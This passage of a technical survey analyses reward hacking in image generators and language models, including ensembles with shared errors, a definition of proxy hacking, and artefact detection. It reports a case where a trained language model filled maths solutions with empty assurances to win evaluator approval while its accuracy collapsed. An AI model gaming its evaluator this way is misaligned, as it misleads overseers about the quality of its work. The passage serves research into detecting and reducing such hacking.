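In the last row of the table, lowering the aesthetic target to 0.625 and keeping all the others at their maximum raised GenEval by about 7 points. Removing the aesthetic reward before training raised it by 6 points in the experiment with real captions. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the captions differ, but adjusting the finished generator seems to recover about as much as retraining without the reward. Lowering the target also matched the GenEval score from generating 128 images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest ImageReward.

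The other methods give less freedom, because their settings must add up to 1. With two rewards, turning one down turns the other up by the same amount, so a developer can't turn both down. Suppose one copy in a rewarded soup makes colours 30% too strong and the other makes them 20% too strong. If the fault mixes in proportion, every mixture is between 20% and 30% too strong. A developer could get below 20% by adding the original generator's weights to the mixture. Giving them a half share would reduce the fault to between 10% and 15%, but would also lose some of the real improvement.

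In ParetoSlider's main text-to-image test, the generator was trained for six epochs on PickScore and CLIP score before it learned the settings. Any fault from that stage is therefore present at every setting, including the one that gives photorealism no weight. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that a single badly specified reward, such as a sketch reward that responds to greyscale pictures, can distort the whole range of trade-offs. Replacing one sketch reward with another also changed the images at the same setting, so a setting's effect depends on the reward model used.

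If training has overoptimised a reward, human ratings should be highest at some setting between ignoring that reward and following it fully. None of these experiments tests this with human ratings of images across a range of settings. Parrot's human study didn't compare different token choices, and the results for the other methods' adjustable settings are automatic scores.

MIRO's experiment with the aesthetic target comes closest. GenEval peaked at 74.9 with a target of 0.625 and fell to 67.7 at the maximum. OpenAI's CLIP score, which like GenEval was not a training reward, peaked at a target of 0.375. These peaks suggest that the maximum is too high, but GenEval checks objects, colours and positions, not whether people would accept a few more mistakes for a prettier picture. Dufour and colleagues also chose 0.625 because it gave the best GenEval score, so the reported 75 may be slightly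 too high.

A user without human ratings could easily miss the peak. The aesthetic score kept rising up to the maximum target, from 3.7 to 6.3, and HPSv2 and PickScore rose with it. Anyone who chose the setting by those three scores would have picked the maximum target, where GenEval had fallen by 7 points.

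## How much does an ensemble gain when its members share errors?

The three scores that kept rising with the aesthetic target in Dufour and colleagues' experiment all come from networks built on CLIP, so their agreement may be little better evidence than a single score. Four reward models in an ensemble are likewise less informative than four independent ones if they tend to overrate the same images, and a simple statistical model quantifies the difference.

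### The limit on averaging

Suppose each of $k$ reward models gives an image its gold value plus an error, $R_i = G + e_i$. The errors average zero and have nothing to do with $G$. Each has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a sum adds up every variance and covariance, here $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the averaged error:

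$$V = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Extra members shrink only the second term. However many the developer adds, $V$ never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$.

When $\rho$ is positive, we can think of each error as a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a private part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks the private part but leaves the shared part unchanged. A disagreement penalty doesn't detect the shared part either. With four members and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the average variance between their scores is 0.75 if the errors are independent, but only 0.15 if $\rho = 0.8$.

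The average reward has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+V}$ with gold when the gold variance is 1. If the scores are also normally distributed, we can work out what happens in best-of-n selection. Let $m_n$ be the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.34 for $n = 64$. The selected image's proxy score is on average $m_n\sqrt{1+V}$ above the mean, and its gold value is $m_n/\sqrt{1+V}$ above the mean. The proxy–gold gap is therefore

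$$\frac{m_n V}{\sqrt{1+V}}.$$

The table gives the results for best-of-64 with $\sigma^2 = 1$, each figure rounded separately.

| Rewards | $V$ | Correlation with gold | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.71 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 0.89 | 2.62 | 2.10 | 0.52 |
| Four, $\rho = 0.8$ | 0.85 | 0.74 | 3.19 | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| Unlimited, $\rho = 0.8$ | 0.80 | 0.75 | 3.14 | 1.75 | 1.40 |

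Four independent rewards close about two-thirds of the gap. Four rewards whose errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$ close about an eighth, and adding more members never closes more than a sixth. At that correlation, an unlimited ensemble is equivalent to 1.25 independent rewards, so a developer would do better with two rewards whose errors are unrelated.

Real rewards are probably noisier than the ones in this example. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings in eight categories of prompts that combine objects, attributes and relations. PickScore's rank correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.52, and HPS's from 0.22 to 0.60. The ratings are also noisy, so the rewards may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. If a reward's correlation with gold is 0.30, which corresponds to $\sigma^2 = 10$, four independent rewards would raise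 it to 0.53, but four with $\rho = 0.8$ would raise it only to 0.32. An ensemble could gain more when its rewards are noisier, but it also loses more of that gain when they share errors.

### Where a real decline comes from

Normally distributed errors never make the gold score fall, as in the case Gao and colleagues worked through, and this holds whatever their correlation. The score falls only if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or if the errors grow as images become less like the reward model's training images.

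Heavy tails alone can make best-of-n choose worse images as the pool grows. Suppose one image in 1,000 is a ruined picture with a gold value of −3, and the reward model gives it a score of 10. All the other images follow the normal model with $\sigma^2 = 1$. The expected gold value of the selected image is 1.18 with a pool of 16 and 1.37 with 64, then drops to 0.87 with 256 and −1.05 with 1,000, while the proxy score keeps rising.

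An ensemble helps when its members don't share the same flaw. If one of four members gives the ruined picture 10 but the other three correctly score it at −3, its average is 0.25 and it almost never wins. If all four give it 10, its average is 10 and it wins whenever it appears.

The overall correlation between errors is a poor guide to this problem, which depends on whether the members most overrate the same images. If the errors are independent on every other image, this one shared flaw raises the correlation to only about 0.14. A test on 300 images has a 74% chance of containing no ruined picture, in which case the developer would measure a correlation near zero and expect the full benefit of four independent rewards.

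Training makes this worse because each update makes high-scoring images more likely. A flaw in those images that initially appears once in 1,000 samples can become common, and the generator may start producing images that no pool from the original model would contain.

### Why agreement on ordinary images isn't enough

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make this change part of their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, which here is the generator before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. Requiring the correlation excludes proxies that were poor from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

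The researchers tested the definition in five settings. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers optimised it, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while everyone else stood still. The language-model setting is closer to image generation, and it used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Optimising the proxy without a penalty for moving away from the base policy lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. In all five settings, the proxy and the true reward correlated at first, and the true reward then fell.

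The paper also proves how much the initial correlation can guarantee. If $r$ is the correlation on the base policy's outputs, and $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ are the improvements in proxy and true reward, then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of $R$ and $\tilde R$ on the base policy's outputs. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and it grows very fast when the new policy favours outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

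For best-of-n selection without ties, $\chi^2$ equals $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which is about 7.3 for $n = 16$. At that $n$, the bound guarantees a gold improvement of at least 0.63 standard deviations for the table's ensemble of four independent rewards. For a single reward, or for four at $\rho = 0.8$, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. By $n = 64$ it is negative for the independent rewards too. The normal model predicted steady improvement in all these cases, but unlike the bound, it assumed that the errors on selected images resemble those on ordinary ones.

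Laidlaw and colleagues use the result to argue for penalising $\chi^2$ divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. In the language-model setting, the best $\chi^2$ penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty gave 16.81, both slightly above the base policy's.

The same reasoning applies to agreement between two reward models. They may agree on every image the original generator makes, but an ensemble helps only if they diverge on the new kinds of image the generator produces during training.

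### What different pretraining adds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the best-controlled test of this question on language models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the same network, T5, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each copy was trained on. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

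A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models, each built from a different pretrained copy. A fine-tune ensemble, the kind Coste and colleagues tested, combines five built from the same copy. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so Eisenstein and colleagues made the members' scores comparable by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

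The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out human choices. On TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Their differences appeared when each model chose the best of 64 summaries and the other models scored its choice. The model that made the choice scored it 2.21 points above a random summary, while models from the same pretrained copy scored it 1.96 points above and models from other copies 1.68. Scoring with models from the same copy therefore revealed less than half as much exaggeration as scoring with models from other copies (0.25 points compared with 0.53).

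These figures allow a rough estimate of $\rho$. Under the normal model, the second model's gain divided by the first model's gain equals the correlation between their scores, which is

$$\frac{1+\rho\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The ratio is 0.89 within a pretrained copy and 0.76 across copies. If the errors vary as much as the gold score, so that $\sigma^2 = 1$, then $\rho$ is about 0.77 within a copy and 0.52 across copies. The 0.8 in the earlier example is therefore realistic for models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. The ratios are almost the same for best-of-2 as for best-of-64, so this amount of selection doesn't seem to reduce agreement between the reward models. During reinforcement learning, however, their rank correlations fell, especially with a weak KL penalty, and were lower for models with different pretraining.

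The table shows how often the selected answer beat an ordinary one. The ensembles use the mean score, and the judge is a larger T5 reward model.

| Task | Size of reward models | Single | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
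| Helpful dialogue, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful dialogue, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful dialogue, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble does best in every row. For the largest models on TL;DR, it gains 4.7 points over a single model, compared with 2.0 for the fine-tune ensemble. The method of combining scores mattered less than the type of ensemble. With the same five models, taking the mean score gave 90.0%, the mean minus the standard deviation gave 89.5%, and the lowest score gave 88.3%.

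The T5 judge was trained on the same human choices as the models it was judging, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on this preference data. PaLM 2 also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models. It rated the pretrain ensemble above the fine-tune ensemble on TL;DR, but the difference on dialogue was not significant. Its ratings also showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's did, as we would expect if the T5 judge shared some of the models' errors.

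In reinforcement learning, the effect of pretraining shows most clearly when the KL penalty gets weaker. These are the T5 judge's scores on TL;DR, again using the mean for the ensembles:

| Size of reward models | KL weight | Single | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
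| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With the medium-sized reward models, weakening the penalty lowered the judge's score for the single model and the fine-tune ensemble but raised it for the pretrain ensemble. With the smallest models all three scores fell, though the pretrain ensemble's fell least. With the largest, all three rose, and the two kinds of ensemble were level by the weakest penalty. In these runs, pretraining the ensemble members differently seems to delay overoptimisation but not necessarily prevent it.

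### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five patterns in the trained language models' outputs that even the pretrain ensembles had not prevented. In the dialogue task, about half of the answers became lists. Lists made up only about 8% of the human preference data, and were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. In a third task, where the reward was for factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for error.

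In each case, each member produced the same habit when used alone. People had slightly preferred longer TL;DR summaries, so every model learned to favour length, and no training examples showed when longer stopped being better. Changing the pretraining seed doesn't change this, because all five models learned from the same preference data. On the factual task, where one simple trick worked against every model, ensembles helped only slightly and the two kinds hardly differed.

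More varied models might do better. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that an evaluator, which wasn't shown the right answer, would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training went on much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances, such as a claim that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

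They then tried an ensemble of four evaluators, adding frozen versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. These come from different developers, so they should differ more than five T5 models with different seeds. The reward became noticeably smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The trained model had found formulaic solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

This result is hard to dismiss for two reasons. The gold score used the real answer to each problem, so no shared flaw in a judge could distort it. The crowd's reward was also already somewhat cautious, because it averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If three evaluators give 0.99 and one gives 0.01, the plain average is 0.75, but averaging logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.31, so a single firm objection would have lowered the reward a lot. However, one of the four evaluators was the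 model in training, and the paper didn't test using the lowest score as the reward.

Giving the evaluator the correct answers for a few prompts worked better than adding the extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

### What image rewards have in common

The common image rewards have several shared origins, according to published descriptions. The table draws on *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, *ReNO* and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026).

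| Reward | Network | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, as used in *ReNO* | CLIP ViT-H/14 | none |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | choices by users of a web app |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | choices on prompts from DiffusionDB and COCO captions |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP image encoder | ratings from 1 to 10 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | rankings on prompts from DiffusionDB |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | about 1 million choices on images from a wider range of generators |

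PickScore and HPSv2 resemble a fine-tune ensemble because both start from the same kind of CLIP network, though their preference data differ. ImageReward starts from a different network but shares a source of prompts with HPSv2. Pairing PickScore or HPSv2 with ImageReward should therefore give more independent errors than pairing them with each other, and HPSv3 should add further variety.

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward also all date from 2023, so their training images came from generators older than Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which developers now train using these rewards. All three may be unreliable on the newer images at the same time. Hong and colleagues found a similar shared weakness in eight existing rewards, none of which reliably scored clean images above ones with artefacts.

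Still, a common network doesn't produce identical errors, as the different colour biases that Shen and colleagues found in HPSv2 and PickScore show.

### Measured correlations

No published table seems to show how the errors of HPS, PickScore and ImageReward correlate, either on ordinary images or on images from a generator trained against one of them. The closest measurements are for other scores.

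*What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP score with three other measures of how well an image matches its prompt: TIFA, VPEval and DSG. In these three, a language model turns the prompt into questions or small programs, and vision models supply the answers. On real and generated images, the three had medium to strong correlations with one another and mostly weak ones with CLIP score. Part of the agreement may come from how the test was set up, because the researchers used the same BLIP-2 model to answer questions for all three. The three measures probably also share a bias towards answering "yes", much like the evaluators in the mathematics experiment.

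Wi, Kim and Kim (2026) compared reward correlations before and after training in *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*. They scored each concept in a prompt separately, such as an object, its colour and its number, across groups of 10 images. The share of score pairs that were negatively correlated rose with the number of concepts in the prompt, both in the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 and after training with Flow-GRPO. Their method, which gives more weight to concepts that correlate poorly with the rest, kept this share low. But these rewards measure different qualities, so their correlations don't show whether the rewards share errors. A negative correlation here means that the generator gets one concept right at the expense of another.

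Measuring shared errors would require human ratings of the same images before and after training. A researcher could remove the part of each reward that the ratings explain, then correlate the remainders across rewards. Each image would need many raters, because noise in the ratings would enter every reward's error and make the errors look more alike than they are.

Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in an appendix. They used HPS (the original version), PickScore and ImageReward in turn, first to select the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then to fine-tune the generator with ReFL. They scored every result with ImageReward and had people compare the images with the original generator's. The table shows their results on prompts from real users.

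| Reward used | Selection: rise in ImageReward | Selection: human win rate | Fine-tuning: rise in ImageReward | Fine-tuning: human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.52 | 67.2% | 0.37 | 52.9% |
| PickScore | 0.60 | 72.2% | 0.36 | 56.9% |
| ImageReward | 1.23 | 73.3% | 0.50 | 58.4% |

In the selection test, ImageReward rated its own choices twice as far above the baseline as PickScore's choices, but people liked the two about equally. The same ratio as before gives ImageReward's scores a correlation of about 0.42 with HPS and 0.49 with PickScore. Both are well below the 0.76 for T5 models with different pretraining, so an ensemble of these rewards could gain more than Eisenstein's did. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how much of the error is shared, because that also depends on $\sigma^2$. A score correlation of 0.49 implies unrelated errors if $\sigma^2 = 1$, but an error correlation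 of about 0.3 if $\sigma^2 = 3$.

The fine-tuning results are less encouraging. Fine-tuning on HPS raised the ImageReward score by 0.37, about 70% of the rise from selecting with HPS. The human win rate was 52.9%, below the 62% or so we might expect if ImageReward were as good a guide to fine-tuned images as to selected ones. ImageReward was not used in that training and has a different network, yet both it and HPS seem to have overrated the fine-tuned images. The evidence is weak, since a few large improvements can raise an average score without winning many comparisons, and Xu and colleagues report no margins of error for these figures.

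## Does adding rewards reduce hacking in image generators, and which additions help?

Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggested that two rewards built on different networks can overrate the same images, but the team trained on only one reward at a time. Hong and colleagues trained the same generator on single rewards and on a pair, then looked for faults that none of the rewards detected. The generator, Janus-Pro, draws a picture patch by patch as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. The training prompts came from *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that trained Janus-Pro on a mix of rewards.

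### One reward or two

Three of the four training runs used one reward each: HPS, the Grounding DINO detector, or ORM, the fine-tuned judge of prompt match. The fourth used HPS and the detector together. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

Each single reward improved what it measured but made something else worse. In the detector and ORM runs, the score used for training rose steadily while the HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. In the HPS run, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while the detector and ORM scores fell, and the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently in any run.

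Training on HPS and the detector together gave smaller but steadier gains. However, HPS still dominated the training, and the images stayed oversaturated.

Hong and colleagues treat the falling scores as reward hacking, but some of the decline may occur because the training reward omits the qualities those scores measure. A detector's score doesn't depend on attractive lighting, so a generator trained on it isn't rewarded for preserving that lighting. Adding HPS can help because its score does depend on how an image looks.

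Adding a second reward helps less with faults that neither reward detects. All four runs produced distorted objects, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

### A fault that most rewards miss

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether reward models detect such distortions. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged one to be free of artefacts and the other to contain them. Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the clean image higher, with ties counting as half.

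| Reward | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Distorted image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so HPS and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA, an image-quality score, rated the distorted image higher more often than not. The detector usually scored the clean image higher when its scores differed, but it gave both images the same score in 71% of the pairs. Under GRPO, a tie doesn't train the generator to produce one image over the other.

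One pair of images shows why combining these rewards may not help. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the clean image scored 0.227 on HPS, 0.9 on the detector and 0.60 on ORM, while the distorted image scored 0.290, 0.9 and 1.0. The distorted image would rank higher under a weighted sum with any positive weights, and also if images were ranked by their lowest score. Under Pareto selection, it would dominate the clean image.

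The test gives direct evidence that the rewards share an error. If people mark an image down for a distorted hand and none of the rewards do, every reward overrates that image. But ImageReward and UnifiedReward were clearly better than chance at detecting distortion, so a mixture containing them might have reduced the problem, though none of the four runs used either. The table doesn't show how often several rewards misjudged the same pair.

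Rewards built on different networks may still share a fault. *DiT-Reward* tested one reward built on a diffusion model and another built on a vision-language model, and visible damage appeared at a similar stage in both training runs, around step 1,020. The symptoms were also similar, with faces and objects becoming rigid and front-facing and invented details accumulating. We can't measure how much of the error the two rewards shared without scoring the same damaged images with both.

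### Asking about artefacts directly

Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward to fill this gap. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probabilities of the two answers as a score:

$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2, the image scores 0.75.

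The vision-language model's weights don't change. The researchers started with a short question and about 200 images, some clean and some distorted. An automatic procedure took examples that the model got wrong with the current question, proposed reasons for the mistakes and rewrote the question. It tested the new versions on the labelled images, kept the best ones and repeated. One resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

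ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 0.80. The paper doesn't report whether the images used to improve the question were separate from the test pairs, so this figure may be too high. Even if 0.80 is accurate, the reward scores the distorted image higher in about one pair in five, so a generator could still exploit it.

The next table shows the results of adding ArtifactReward to the researchers' training runs. GPT-4o rated the images for realism on WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require general knowledge. The three-reward mix comes from *T2I-R1*, which also trains the generator to write a plan before generating an image, so that row may differ from the others in training method as well as rewards.

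| Training rewards | Realism, 1 billion parameters | With ArtifactReward | Realism, 7 billion parameters | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS + detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Three-reward mix | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Every training run of the smaller generator ended with higher realism than the original model, including the runs that the researchers describe as hacked. If GPT-4o's realism rating is the gold objective, training improved the generator, although an earlier checkpoint might have been better still. The original model scored only 0.36, so almost any training may have helped it.

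The results from the larger generator are better evidence that combining rewards can reduce damage. Training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and training on the detector alone lowered it to 0.52. Training on both raised it to 0.57. The rating for consistency with the prompt was also highest with both rewards, at 0.48, compared with 0.43 for the original model, 0.42 with HPS alone and 0.44 with the detector alone.

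ArtifactReward, which was designed to check realism, improved it more than the detector did. Adding the detector to HPS raised realism by 0.03 on the smaller generator and 0.10 on the larger one, while adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised it by 0.12 and 0.19. When ArtifactReward was already included, adding the detector did not raise realism further, but it did improve consistency, which the detector was designed to check.

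ArtifactReward also lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic rating of the smaller generator's images, from 0.61 to 0.55 when added to HPS and from 0.60 to 0.52 when added to HPS and the detector. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o's aesthetic rating somewhat shares HPS's bias towards strong colour, which makes it a poor test of whether a generator has exploited HPS.

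### How far to trust the judges

People labelled the 202 pairs, but Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators' images. ArtifactReward uses one vision-language model to judge whether an image looks unrealistic, and WISE uses another to rate its realism. Some of the improvement in the WISE rating could come from mistakes that the two models share.

A second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned judge models, shows less benefit from ArtifactReward. Its perception score covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics. On the smaller generator, it was 0.406 before training, 0.424 after training on HPS, 0.446 with HPS and ArtifactReward, and 0.448 with HPS and the detector. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector changed the score by only 0.001 on the smaller generator and lowered it from 0.462 to 0.456 on the larger one.

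Scores from EvalAlign, another judge model, support ArtifactReward more strongly. EvalAlign's faithfulness score measures how well an image's content matches reality. For the smaller generator, this score was 0.76 before training and between 0.76 and 0.78 after training on any of the existing rewards or mixes. With ArtifactReward, it rose to between 0.88 and 0.93. The results for the larger generator need more caution because the figures for the detector alone and for HPS plus the detector are identical to four decimal places, both with and without ArtifactReward, so one pair may be a copying error.

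The judges agree that ArtifactReward helps when added to HPS alone. They disagree about how much it helps when HPS and the detector are already combined. Human ratings would be the most direct way to settle this.

### People rank some reward mixes

Jiang and colleagues asked people to compare different reward choices, but only on a small scale. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on the average of three rewards. HPS rated general preference, Grounding DINO checked objects, their number and their positions, and GIT, a model that answers questions about images, checked attributes. For "a red dog and a yellow cat", the GIT reward is the average of its normalised probabilities of answering "yes" to "a red dog?" and "a yellow cat?".

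Eight graduate students ranked images from four versions of the generator by visual appeal alone. An image earned 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last, so the average score across the four versions had to be 1.5.

| Training rewards | Average points |
|---|---|
| GIT alone | 0.22 |
| A different single reward | 1.78 |
| HPS + detector | 1.94 |
| HPS + detector + GIT | 2.06 |

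The paper is inconsistent about the second row. Its main table attributes the score to ORM, but the appendix says the students saw images from a generator trained on the detector.

Both mixes beat both single rewards, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that using several rewards prevents overfitting to any one of them. But the students didn't see images from a generator trained on HPS alone. The mixes may have looked better because they included HPS, the only one of these rewards meant to measure appeal, rather than because combining rewards prevented overfitting.

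GIT's result shows that a benchmark can miss flaws that people see. On T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects, attributes and relations, the generator trained on GIT alone did better than the final three-reward version on four of six measures (colour, shape, texture and complex prompts). Yet the students ranked the GIT-only generator's images last in most comparisons.

Adding rewards didn't always improve the results either. When the researchers added ORM as a fourth reward, all six benchmark scores fell. The colour score dropped from 0.81 to 0.76 and the spatial score from 0.34 to 0.28. The students didn't rate this version, so we don't know whether its images also looked worse.

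### Checklists and preference rewards in 2026

Ban and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training FLUX.2-dev on different parts of their reward system. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained generator won against the original, so a value below 0.5 means training made the images worse according to the judge. The judges were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. "Arena" is the researchers' own preference model.

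| Training rewards | Arena, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prompt checklist only | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Preference model + checklist | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| Both + check for unwanted additions | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |

A preference model alone gave mixed results, and the checklist alone made the generator worse. With both rewards, the generator beat the original according to both judges. The preference-only generator added generic decoration and sometimes ignored requested content, while the checklist-only generator lost detail and style. Each reward seems to have made up for what the other missed.

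This happened even though the Arena preference model and the checklist judge both use Qwen3.6-27B. Two rewards built on the same network aren't redundant if they measure different things. The preference model predicts which picture people will vote for, and the judge checks the prompt's requirements one at a time.

Adding similar rewards worked much less well. The researchers trained the generator with a published recipe based on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score, which all descend from CLIP. The resulting generator won 29.0% of comparisons according to Gemini and 39.6% according to GPT-5.4, compared with 46.1% and 51.7% for PickScore alone. The recipe also included stages with GenEval and OCR rewards, so we can't attribute the whole difference to HPSv2 and CLIP score.

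How a developer adds a reward also affects the win rate. Applying the check for unwanted additions to every prompt, not just strict ones, lowered the Arena version's win rate, as judged by Gemini, from 0.642 to 0.605. Using the exploit detectors as a veto gave a win rate of 0.635, compared with 0.526 when their scores were added as an ordinary reward.

Improving the preference model also helped. With the same checklist and checks, the win rate was 0.537 with a preference model trained on about 10,000 votes and 0.607 with one trained on about 100,000. The full model reached 0.642. Replacing a weak reward may therefore help as much as adding another.

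For each run, Ban and colleagues used Gemini to choose the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts for which they report results. This makes the win rates judged by Gemini somewhat too high. They also ran each experiment with only one random seed.

Human votes support the combined system. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on the Arena leaderboard, most of them before the researchers added a run with the veto and averaged the two generators' weights. The earlier version scored 1,190 points, within the margin of error of the final score. But the researchers entered only these two versions in the public vote, so people didn't compare either one with a generator trained on the preference model alone. The evidence that several rewards beat one still comes from Gemini and GPT-5.4.

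In the closest human comparison, PG-OT beat training on HP alone in 61% of cases. PG-OT also changed how the generator used the rewards, so even this result doesn't isolate the effect of using more than one reward.

### Retraining the reward

All of these additions leave the reward models fixed during training, so an exploit keeps earning a high reward once the generator finds it. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the reward model as the generator changes. The method is called Adv-GRPO because it trains the two models against each other.

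The method needs reference images of good quality. For each prompt, the researchers used Qwen-Image, another generator, to make eight. The program compares the average reward of these references with the average reward of the images from the generator in training. If the generated images score higher, it treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains part of the reward model to minimise

$$-\log R_\phi(x_{\text{ref}}) - \log\big(1 - R_\phi(x_{\text{gen}})\big),$$

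averaged over reference images $x_{\text{ref}}$ and generated images $x_{\text{gen}}$. This raises the scores of the references and lowers those of the generated images. If the generated images had earned high scores through oversaturated colours that the references lacked, the reward model could learn to stop rewarding those colours.

An OCR reward has no weights to retrain, so for text prompts the researchers combined it with the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference. This version adds a new kind of reward in a weighted sum rather than changing the reward during training.

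In the experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary Flow-GRPO training raised PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, and Adv-GRPO raised it to 22.78. Training on the OCR reward raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91 with both methods. On these scores alone, the two methods are almost indistinguishable.

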